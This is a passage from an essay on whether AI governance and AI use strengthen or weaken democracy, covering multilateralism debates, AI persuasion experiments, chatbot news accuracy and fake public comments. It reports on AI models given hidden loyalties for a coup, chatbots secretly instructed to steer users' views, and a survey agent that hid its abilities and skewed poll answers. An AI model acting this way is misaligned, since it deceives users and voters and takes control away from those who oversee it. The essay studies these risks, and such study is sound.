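Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009) go further in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, arguing that membership in international bodies can make a country's own democracy work better. They define democracy as the ability of the people as a whole to govern themselves, on reflection, over the long run. In their view, this requires elections, limits on special interests, rights for minorities and well-informed debate, and they think international bodies can help with the last three.

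Keohane and colleagues base their case on special interests mostly on trade. Each protected industry gains a lot from its own tariff, while the cost is spread over millions of shoppers who never organise against it. This imbalance led to the United States' record tariffs of 1930. When countries cut tariffs in exchange for one another's cuts, exporters gain a reason to lobby for lower tariffs, which benefits shoppers. On minorities, Keohane and colleagues point to the European Court of Human Rights, which had issued more than 8,000 judgments since 1960 and ruled for the person bringing the case about 80% of the time. On debate, they cite the international scientific panels on climate change and the ozone layer, which gave politicians and the public better evidence than most countries could have gathered alone.

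Gartzke and Naoi (2011) reply in *Multilateralism and Democracy* that this confuses good results with democratic procedure. They argue that representation makes a government democratic, and that a policy that leaves people better off does not make up for taking the decision away from them. They also doubt that special interests are confined to domestic politics. If an international body can decide who wins and loses, lobbyists will target it, and voters cannot remove its officials. They add that the 1934 American law that began the tariff cuts was a domestic law for two-country deals, intended to help exporters.

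In their reply, *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2011) say they never claimed the effect was always good. They agree that lobbying of international bodies is a serious problem, and they leave open the question of when such bodies resist it better than national governments do. That question matters a great deal for frontier AI, because a handful of rich companies have a lot at stake.

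Dahl and his critics are partly answering different questions. Dahl asks whether an international body can itself be a democracy, and nobody in this dispute shows that it can. His critics ask whether joining one can improve democracy at home, and sometimes it clearly can. Dahl's objection is strongest when a shared body decides matters that divide voters and no national legislature can reopen the decision. The optimistic view is most plausible when most members are working democracies, each member has approved the arrangement through its own representative institutions, and outside groups can follow and contest the body's work.

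It also helps if democracies already delegate the subject at home. Keohane and colleagues expect countries to hand over technical regulation and central banking more readily than taxes, welfare or immigration. AI policy includes technical work similar to testing a medicine, such as measuring whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but also decisions closer to setting taxes, such as how to support people who lose their jobs to AI. An agreement that covers both, as Amodei's coalition would, is harder to justify as a delegation to experts.

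### Two precedents

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement shows what can happen when negotiators involve the public only at the end. The United States, the European Union, Japan and eight other governments began formal talks in 2008 on common rules for enforcing copyrights and trademarks, including online. They did not publish an official draft until April 2010, after leaks and after the European Parliament demanded openness. By then, American officials had shown parts of the text to selected outsiders, many from industry, who signed confidentiality agreements. The Obama administration planned to join without a vote in Congress.

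The European side did not have that option. In December 2009, in the middle of the talks, a change to the EU's treaties had given the European Parliament a veto over trade agreements. The EU signed ACTA in January 2012. Large street protests followed, especially in Poland, and in July the Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Only Japan ratified ACTA, which never took effect.

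ACTA fits the two-table theory closely. Secrecy kept the range of acceptable deals wide while negotiators wrote the text, and publicity then shrank it to nothing. ACTA also supports the sceptics, since officials consulted industry long before they consulted voters. But the European Parliament stopped the agreement, which shows that an elected check above the nation state can work, even in the organisation Dahl used in 1998 as his evidence of elite bargaining. The check was blunt, however, because the Parliament could not remove only the internet provisions, and its rejection wasted four years of diplomacy.

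Bank regulators cooperated more quietly. Central bank governors from a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee in 1974, and in 1988 it agreed that banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary company loan counted in full and a home mortgage counted half, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans and $4 million for the same amount of mortgages. Simmons described how British and American regulators shaped the scheme and other financial centres largely followed.

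The Basel Committee's rules have no legal force of their own. In the United States, regulators propose them, take public comments and issue them under powers granted by Congress. In the EU, the Parliament and national ministers pass them as legislation. Both have departed from the committee's text when it suited them. This arrangement does fairly well on authorisation and the freedom to amend, and it has lasted for decades, while ACTA never took effect.

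The Basel Committee does worse on informed public debate. Few voters have heard of it, and the people who comment on its drafts are mostly bankers. The 2004 version of its rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, with a supervisor's approval, and the financial crisis showed that many of those calculations were far too optimistic. When American regulators proposed tougher requirements in 2023, national adoption gave everyone a second chance to object, and the big banks were best placed to use it. They campaigned against the proposal, and the next year the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans to cut the increase by about half.

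Keohane and colleagues mention the Basel Committee as a source of expertise that countries would otherwise lack. Gartzke and Naoi point to a 1998 study by Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, who argue that American politicians pushed for the committee's 1988 accord to satisfy voters angry about bank bailouts while shifting much of the cost to Japanese banks. These descriptions could both be accurate, since the accord made many banks safer and also served the interests of the United States, which pushed hardest for it.

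Basel is the better of the two models for AI, mainly because officials can agree on a technical standard while each legislature keeps the right to change it. Its weakness is that it relies on the regulated firms for knowledge, and AI regulators depend on companies at least as much as bank supervisors do.

### What AI makes harder

The ACTA negotiators could have published their drafts without endangering anyone. But some questions in joint tests of AI models have to stay secret, so legislators cannot fully judge what they are ratifying.

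After the attacks of September 2001, the United Nations Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people whom a committee, meeting in closed session, had listed as linked to terrorism. In Europe the measures affected about 450 people and organisations, who had none of the usual rights of an accused person. Keohane and colleagues, who generally favour international bodies, treat this as a case of such a body spreading antidemocratic practices. They object partly because those listed could not answer the evidence, and partly because the rest of the world could not learn whether they were guilty. A joint testing body that blocked AI models on the basis of classified evidence would invite the same objections.

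A frontier developer can advise Washington, London and Brussels on an agreement about its own products, while knowing more about them than any of the three governments. Putnam noticed a similar pattern in some mining negotiations, where the same multinational company privately advised both the government that hosted the mine and the government of the company's home country. If the governments' experts agree with one another, it may be because the same company advised them. Governments can reduce this risk by paying for their own testers and giving them access to unreleased models.

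Speed is a separate problem. ACTA took four years from the first formal talks to the final vote, and the Basel Committee often takes longer to finish a set of rules. But a release like Kimi K3's can leave governments less than two weeks to respond.

However, a legislature can decide in advance what the executive may do. In the example above, A's legislature could authorise any emergency testing deal between 20 and 50 and require a vote within 90 days to keep it in force. But such limits can rule out deals the legislature would have accepted had it seen them, a drawback Putnam saw in binding instructions generally. Temporary powers can also become permanent through habit, and a 90-day limit does little to protect against an irreversible step, such as giving a partner the weights of a dangerous model.

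### Could executives use AI to escape their checks?

So far the danger has been that leaders use negotiations to get around legislatures. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry about something more drastic. Like Amodei, they expect AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and they describe three ways in which a small group might seize power:

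- A head of state or a company's chief could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems that obey that one person.
- Someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, which would go with it into the army or the ministries that later adopt it.
- A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computer systems or develop weapons.

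AI would remove the informal ratifiers from the two-table game. Unions could not block an agreement by withholding work that machines do, and civil servants could not slow down orders that bypassed them. A legislature would still have its vote, but it would have a harder time making a president respect the result.

Davidson and his co-authors suggest remedies that are mostly familiar from constitutional government. Developers and governments would write down what their AI systems may be used for, and build the systems to refuse to help with a coup even if their own leaders ordered it. Independent auditors would check the systems for hidden loyalties. Several groups would have access to the strongest models, and armed forces would buy from more than one supplier. Amodei's demand that coalition members keep legal safeguards against AI-powered repression has a similar purpose.

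Parts of this argument are open to doubt. It relies on scenarios, since no government has fallen this way. It assumes AI that can replace people in policing, fighting and administration, which takes robots and years of procurement as well as software. Exclusive access also looks hard to keep while the three leading companies are close together and open models are some months behind. A coup leader would still have to deal with courts, regional governments and a public that might refuse to obey.

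These objections are not conclusive. A lead of a few months could be enough if AI progress sped up sharply. A leader who already holds office does not need to seize power by force, and could gradually replace the officials who tend to object while keeping each step technically legal. The second route also depends less on a long lead, because a hidden loyalty could go unnoticed in a model that many agencies use.

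The remedies raise harder objections. Giving more groups access to the most capable models makes a coup less likely but gives thieves and terrorists more places to attack. And if a military system refuses a president's order because its developer trained it to, a private company has in effect decided what an elected government may lawfully do. A legislature could write the rules for refusing orders itself, which would be more democratic, but it would then need inspectors who do not report to the president and have access to the government's own models, including classified ones.

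## Does AI weaken citizens' ability to form political judgements?

Legal limits on a president or a developer are of little use if voters cannot tell when someone has broken them. Informed public debate, one of the four tests of democratic control, depends on citizens' ability to learn about a policy, form a judgement, argue it with others and be heard by government. Many researchers fear that AI is weakening people's ability to learn about policies and judge them. Experiments leave little doubt that a chatbot can change people's political opinions within minutes. It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary life, and other effects of AI may matter more than persuasion.

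### The case for worry

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), make the broadest case. The group works mainly from the University of Toronto, and Bengio is a co-author. They treat government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, comments and complaints, institutions turn these into decisions, and officials explain the decisions so that people can contest them. They list seven ways in which AI could break the loop:

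- Belief homogenization: people rely on a few similar models, and the range of ideas in public debate narrows.
- Belief reinforcement: personalised assistants agree with their users, whose views harden.
- Congested bureaucracy: AI-written submissions swamp the agencies that have to read them.
- Epistemic flood: plausible content becomes much cheaper to produce than to check.
- Unauditable authority: officials and companies use AI to make decisions that nobody can reconstruct afterwards.
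- Normative centralization: governments that buy AI models import the values that developers built into them.
- Power concentration: governments and firms need citizens' work and cooperation less, so they have less reason to listen.

Homogenization, reinforcement and the flood are the most relevant to how citizens form opinions, and none of them requires a model to malfunction. If millions of people ask three similar models what is at stake in a pension reform, most may come away with the same few considerations in mind, even if every answer is polite and correct. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that such a slant would be hard to correct. Rivals can publicly challenge a biased newspaper article, but a chatbot's answer reaches one person in private.

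Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, is more concerned with the information that models lack. Developers train them on records of the past, but democratic life often depends on people revealing knowledge and preferences that nobody has yet recorded. He calls the result "epistemic anachronism" and gives polling as one example. If a council asked a model what residents think of a proposed data centre, for instance, the answer would draw on older arguments in other towns. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, worry about the supply of facts, because the economics of media and technology are further weakening already weak sources of trustworthy information.

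AI could weaken citizens' political judgement in at least four ways. It could persuade people, misinform them, narrow the range of views they meet, or leave them out of practice at reasoning. Each needs its own evidence, because one can occur without the others. For example, a chatbot might persuade people with accurate information, or stay neutral but do so much of the thinking that its users lose the habit.

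### What happens when a chatbot tries to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. They recruited 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 AI models. For each conversation, the researchers told the model to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

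The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers followed up with some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly through factual claims. Telling a model to use evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results give little support to the popular fear that AI will sway voters by exploiting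 each person's private weaknesses.

How developers trained a model also affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, while ten times more computing power added only about 1.6. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a second model that chose which of at least 12 candidate replies to send by predicting which would persuade the participant most. With it, a small open model that can run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Rules that cover only frontier developers would therefore not stop others from using persuasive AI.

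Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Of 466,769 claims, 81% were broadly accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

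The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. That is still bad for voters, because many sensible people take a long list of facts as a sign of a good argument.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues on real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect was larger among people who opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres,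 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Roughly a third of the overall effect remained a month later.

The shift in opinion reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Few Americans had already made up their minds about psychedelics, whereas most had about Trump. Export controls and model testing are probably more like psychedelics in this respect, so opinion on AI policy may be fairly easy to move.

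Lin's group also found that specific evidence made the chatbots more convincing. Most of the chatbots' statements were accurate, but chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more false claims. This difference held across countries and models, even though all the chatbots had instructions to stay factual. One limit is that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put some on their guard and led others to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

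AI can also persuade people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. People who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points in the second, than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral.

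The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Supplying information changed opinions most but increased signatures least among the eight strategies tested. Opinions shifted mainly among people who disagreed at first, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise its supporters without changing anyone's mind, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this effect. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to take part in the conversation.

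### From the laboratory to an electorate

The effect on average public opinion can be estimated by multiplying the shift by the share of people who have the conversation. A 10-point shift among 2% of the population moves the average by 0.2 points. The table also accounts for fading effects and rival messages. Its reach figures are invented, but the 40% figure is close to what Hackenburg and Tappin's group found after a month.

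| Who has a persuasive conversation | Shift at the time | Share left after a month | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, all on one side | 10 points | not yet faded | 0.2 points |
| 2%, all on one side | 10 points | 40% | 0.08 points |
| 20%, all on one side | 10 points | 40% | 0.8 points |
| 15% on one side, 5% on the other | 10 points | 40% | 0.4 points |

A change of 0.2 points would be negligible on most issues, but a shift of that size in votes can decide a close election. In 2016 Trump won Michigan by 0.23 percentage points. If 0.2% of voters there had switched from him to his opponent, the margin would have changed by 0.4 points and he would have lost the state. This comparison overstates the chatbots' influence, because someone who moves from 80 to 70 on an opinion scale still votes the same way.

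The 2% figure may also be far too low over a whole campaign, because more than a billion people use AI and someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear a slanted argument many times. But most of their conversations have nothing to do with politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, less than two months before the American midterm elections. About 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At those rates, a person who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks and something political about once every 12 days.

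Velez and colleagues also ran the best test so far of persuasion in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

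Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the single open conversation. The researchers estimate that in a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the hidden campaign about 1%, though the margin of error on the 1% figure includes zero.

Limited reach was part of the problem. After five weeks, only a third of the targets had heard anything about basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Even so, 40% of the targets never received the message. But limited reach cannot be the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is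 evidently much less persuasive than nine minutes of argument.

The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was largest, while many of the hidden messages were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people with an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the hidden effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. The researchers had not originally planned this comparison, and these people may differ from the rest, but the result is consistent with an effect that fades quickly.

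Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their study could overstate or understate how well a chatbot can persuade. They chose an issue on which few Americans have fixed views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But they gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, as a determined company could. Even so, users of the altered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

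These results support people who think society has been through this panic before. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, the firm that supposedly swayed the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election with adverts matched to voters' personalities. Later research largely debunked the claims for that method. Simon expects AI to face the same obstacles: political views are hard to move, attention is scarce, and people discount sources they distrust. Much earlier, Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues found that the media mostly strengthened existing opinions in the 1940 American election.

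But Lazarsfeld also found that people influenced one another more than the media did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a chatbot is more like an acquaintance than a newspaper because it can answer a person's particular doubts. The experiments support this for people who do discuss politics with a chatbot. The sceptics' stronger argument is that few people will, though that could change if asking a chatbot how to vote became normal.

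Distrust of AI can protect voters from propaganda, but it can also keep them from correcting their mistakes. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus of academic economists against people's economic misconceptions. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Simon's larger worry is that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations will make people trust all of them less, whether or not it changes any votes.

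### Are the answers accurate?

Far more people ask a chatbot for news than ask it how to vote. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that figure from an Ofcom survey. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news and overall trust in news was 37%, its lowest since 2015.

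The main evidence on the quality of AI assistants' answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31% of all answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

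The 45% figure could include answers that were correct but credited to the wrong broadcaster, so the 20% figure is a better guide to how often a voter would come away seriously misinformed. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because AI assistants take their audiences and the broadcasters are lobbying for regulation. The assistants were also improving. According to the EBU, the share of answers with significant problems on the BBC's own material fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Developers have since replaced those models, but the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026.

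In a more recent test, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on these stories and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. But the AI summaries that appear above search results, which people see without choosing to consult an AI, did worse, according to Huo (2026) in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*.

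The two tests are compatible because spotting a well-known piece of propaganda is easier than summarising this morning's news with correct sources. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes how chatbots can also get the facts right but still lend respectability to a conspiracy theory through poor context and judgement, a weakness that a fact-checker's error count would not include.

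Tests with neutral questions may also overstate the models' accuracy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work by Jin and others in which models became markedly less accurate when users signalled that they believed a piece of misinformation, so the people who most need correcting may get the least accurate answers.

### Fewer views, or more stubborn ones?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect shared models to make everyone's arguments more alike and personalised models to push people's beliefs further apart. They address the apparent conflict by distinguishing the terms in which people argue from what they believe. Two neighbours could, for example, use the same phrases to defend opposite conclusions.

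There is decent evidence that models reduce variety in writing. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that model-written text contained less diverse ideas than text written by people. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant could also affect opinions. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one answer. Those who used it wrote more in favour of that answer and then expressed views closer to it in a survey. Velez and colleagues got a similar result in a side experiment on the same subject, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

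Both experiments used models that the researchers had deliberately slanted. The results show that a model's slant can pass to its users, but not how slanted ordinary products are or whether the range of opinion across a country has shrunk.

Even a good model could do harm if enough people relied on it. Suppose 1,001 voters face a question with a right answer, and each, judging independently, has a 52% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 90% of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out, as the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. Now suppose 100 of the voters follow the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time. Each of those 100 is more likely to be right than before, but they all make the same mistakes, and since the other voters are almost evenly split, the 100 usually decide the outcome. The majority is now right only about 61% of the time.

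Real voters were never independent, since they share newspapers, parties and friends. Most political questions also have no agreed right answer. The example still shows why testing each answer for accuracy is not enough, and why competition between developers helps only if their models make different mistakes.

The evidence that AI hardens beliefs is less convincing. Models tend to flatter their users, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that was overly flattering. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that earlier fears about "filter bubbles" on social media were overstated. They say reinforcement would become a problem for society only if AI replaced sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory became common, and companies gained more from keeping users than from correcting them. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI can also loosen beliefs,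 since people who talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them often moved towards its view. Whether AI hardens beliefs may therefore depend largely on whether developers build assistants that disagree with users at all.

### Losing practice

A citizen who asks a chatbot to assess a policy may get a sound answer without learning much about how to assess one. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from mathematics. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom had access to GPT-4 while they practised. Students with an ordinary chat version scored 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI. On a later exam, which everyone took without AI, they scored 17% worse than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely removed this harm.

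Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they surveyed 319 people who used AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI said they put less critical thought into the task. This is weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of their own thinking and may sensibly spend less effort on easy tasks that AI does well.

Neither study tested political reasoning, and the comparison with school mathematics is limited because the students would otherwise have been practising, while many voters would not have thought about the policy at all. For those voters, even a lazy question to a chatbot could be a gain. The loss of practice is more worrying among people who reason on others' behalf, such as legislators' staff, journalists and local activists. If they let a model write the first draft of every argument, the public debate that other voters rely on may become less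 substantial even as each document reads better.

The Turkish result also suggests that how AI is designed matters more than whether people use it. A chatbot that asked voters what they thought before answering, or gave them the best case on each side, might give them more practice at forming political judgements than they get now. Developers have little commercial reason to make this the default, since most users want an answer.

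### When the subject is AI itself

Voters who want to understand a treaty on AI testing may well ask ChatGPT or Claude, which belong to companies that the treaty would regulate. Velez and colleagues chose to study basic income partly because it raises a similar conflict of interest, and they reasoned that a company is more likely to steer users on such a subject than on abortion. AI developers have an interest in how society responds to job losses, and a nonprofit that Sam Altman chairs has studied guaranteed incomes.

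Crude attempts to steer what a chatbot says are easy to catch. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Velez and colleagues think independent auditors could catch subtler attempts by repeatedly putting the same questions to a chatbot and watching for changes. Such audits would work less well against a slant that was present from the start, or one that every leading developer's chatbot shared.

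Such a slant need not involve false or even persuasive sentences. Research on the press has long found that it influences people more by shaping which issues get attention and how they are described than by telling people what to conclude. An assistant that always presented AI policy as a race with China, for example, would make some options look naive before the user had considered them. This kind of influence seems a more plausible danger to informed debate about AI than a chatbot that talks people out of their convictions. But the persuasion experiments could not have detected a change in which issues people think about, because they gave participants an issue and measured how far they agreed with one side of it.

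The trials were also short. The longest treatment lasted eight weeks, while habits of thought and the range of opinion in a country change over years. A trial lasting years would need a comparison group of people who do not use AI, and such people are becoming harder to find.

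## Does AI distort what governments hear from the public?

Between elections, citizens tell officials what they think by writing to legislators, commenting on draft rules, answering polls and posting online. Officials have always had to guess how well these views represent the public, but they could usually assume that each came from a person. AI weakens that assumption most where anyone can easily take part and somebody counts the results, and much less where officials choose whom to ask.

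### Why a letter used to mean something

Writing to a legislator used to take effort, so someone who spent half an hour opposing a bill probably cared about it, and 500 such letters meant that many voters did. Interest groups weakened this signal long ago with postcards and form emails, but offices could spot the identical wording and discount it. A language model can write 500 different letters, in the voices of nurses, pensioners and small landlords, for less than the price of a stamp. Those letters show that someone wanted them written, but not that many voters care about the bill.

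Suppose an agency proposes a rule and 1,000 people comment, 600 of them in favour. An opponent then adds 4,000 AI-generated comments against it. Measured support falls from 60% to 12% (600 out of 5,000), although nobody has changed their mind. Even if the agency learns that 4,000 of the comments are fake, it may not know which ones. Support among the 1,000 real commenters could then be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

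The law requires American agencies to consider the arguments in public comments and explain their decisions, and one good objection can outweigh thousands of slogans. But politicians and board members notice how many comments arrive, and people were faking comments in bulk before chatbots became common. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them under made-up names.

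### An early experiment and a recent case

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists then at Cornell, tested whether legislators' offices treated AI-written letters differently from human ones. Students wrote letters for the left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, including gun control and taxes. GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, used those letters as examples to write hundreds more. *How AI Threatens Democracy* reports that Kreps and Kriner sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates. The rates for human and AI letters differed by only 2% overall and were the same on three of the six issues, according to their report for Brookings.

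Equal reply rates do not prove that the letters fooled anyone, since some offices reply politely to everything. The experiment sent each legislator only about five emails, so it could not show whether a much larger number would change a vote. It mainly shows what an early model, GPT-3, could do. The free chatbots of 2026 are far more capable, so staff who barely distinguished GPT-3's letters from students' letters are unlikely to do better now.

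The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, spent nearly two years preparing new rules on home appliances. The rules would have put fees on gas water heaters and furnaces to encourage people to buy electric ones, according to KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026). Canary Media reports that the district received more than 20,000 opposing comments, which a spokesperson called an unusually high number, and that the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 in June 2025.

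The *Los Angeles Times* later used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology, which reprinted the investigation, reports that district staff confirmed the finding. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company.

Environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate whether the opposition was largely fake. The answer depends largely on whether the people named as senders approved the messages. A resident who clicks a button to approve AI-written wording has in effect signed a petition, which is ordinary lobbying, but a company that sends a message in her name without asking has impersonated her.

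It is also unclear whether the comments changed the result. At least two board members would have had to vote the other way for the rules to pass, and the records do not show why any member voted as they did. The number of comments would have been a poor measure of public opinion with or without AI. Even if every comment was genuine, 20,000 people are about 0.1% of the district's residents, and people who write to air regulators are not a cross-section of them.

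### Can AI contaminate polls?

Many online surveys recruit from panels that people can join to earn small payments, and an AI agent can try to join too. Pollsters who pick people at random do not have this problem. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built such an agent and gave it an invented age, income, education and home state. The agent remembered its earlier answers and typed one key at a time, with plausible mistakes.

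The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. It also hid its abilities, declining 97.7% of the time when Westwood set it tasks that few people can do, such as writing FORTRAN code or reciting the US Constitution.

When Westwood gave the agent a short instruction to favour the Republicans, the share of its answers backing their 2028 presidential candidate rose from 38% to 97%, while the party membership it reported hardly changed. The agent still answered correctly in English when its instructions were in Russian, Mandarin or Korean.

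A few fake respondents can change which candidate leads in a close poll. In a sample of 1,600, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so adding 17 fake respondents who back the trailing candidate would reverse it. Westwood did this calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign and found that between 10 and 52 fake respondents, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead.

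That calculation shows what could happen, but Westwood did not find a poll rigged this way. In a letter, ResearchDMR objects that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a modern panel, which tracks each member's account, devices and behaviour over time. A study that Retraction Watch describes in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the figure was around 16%, but the flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool.

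Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide more independent figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people in person, and kept the five that humans almost never failed but commercial agents often did. They then ran a survey on seven platforms.

| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
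|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

Some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted text or looked up answers. People who hand part of the work to a chatbot are a separate and possibly bigger problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question.

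MTurk respondents at first seemed much more tolerant of using AI to complete surveys than people tested in person. Once Zhang and colleagues removed the answers that had failed the tests, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

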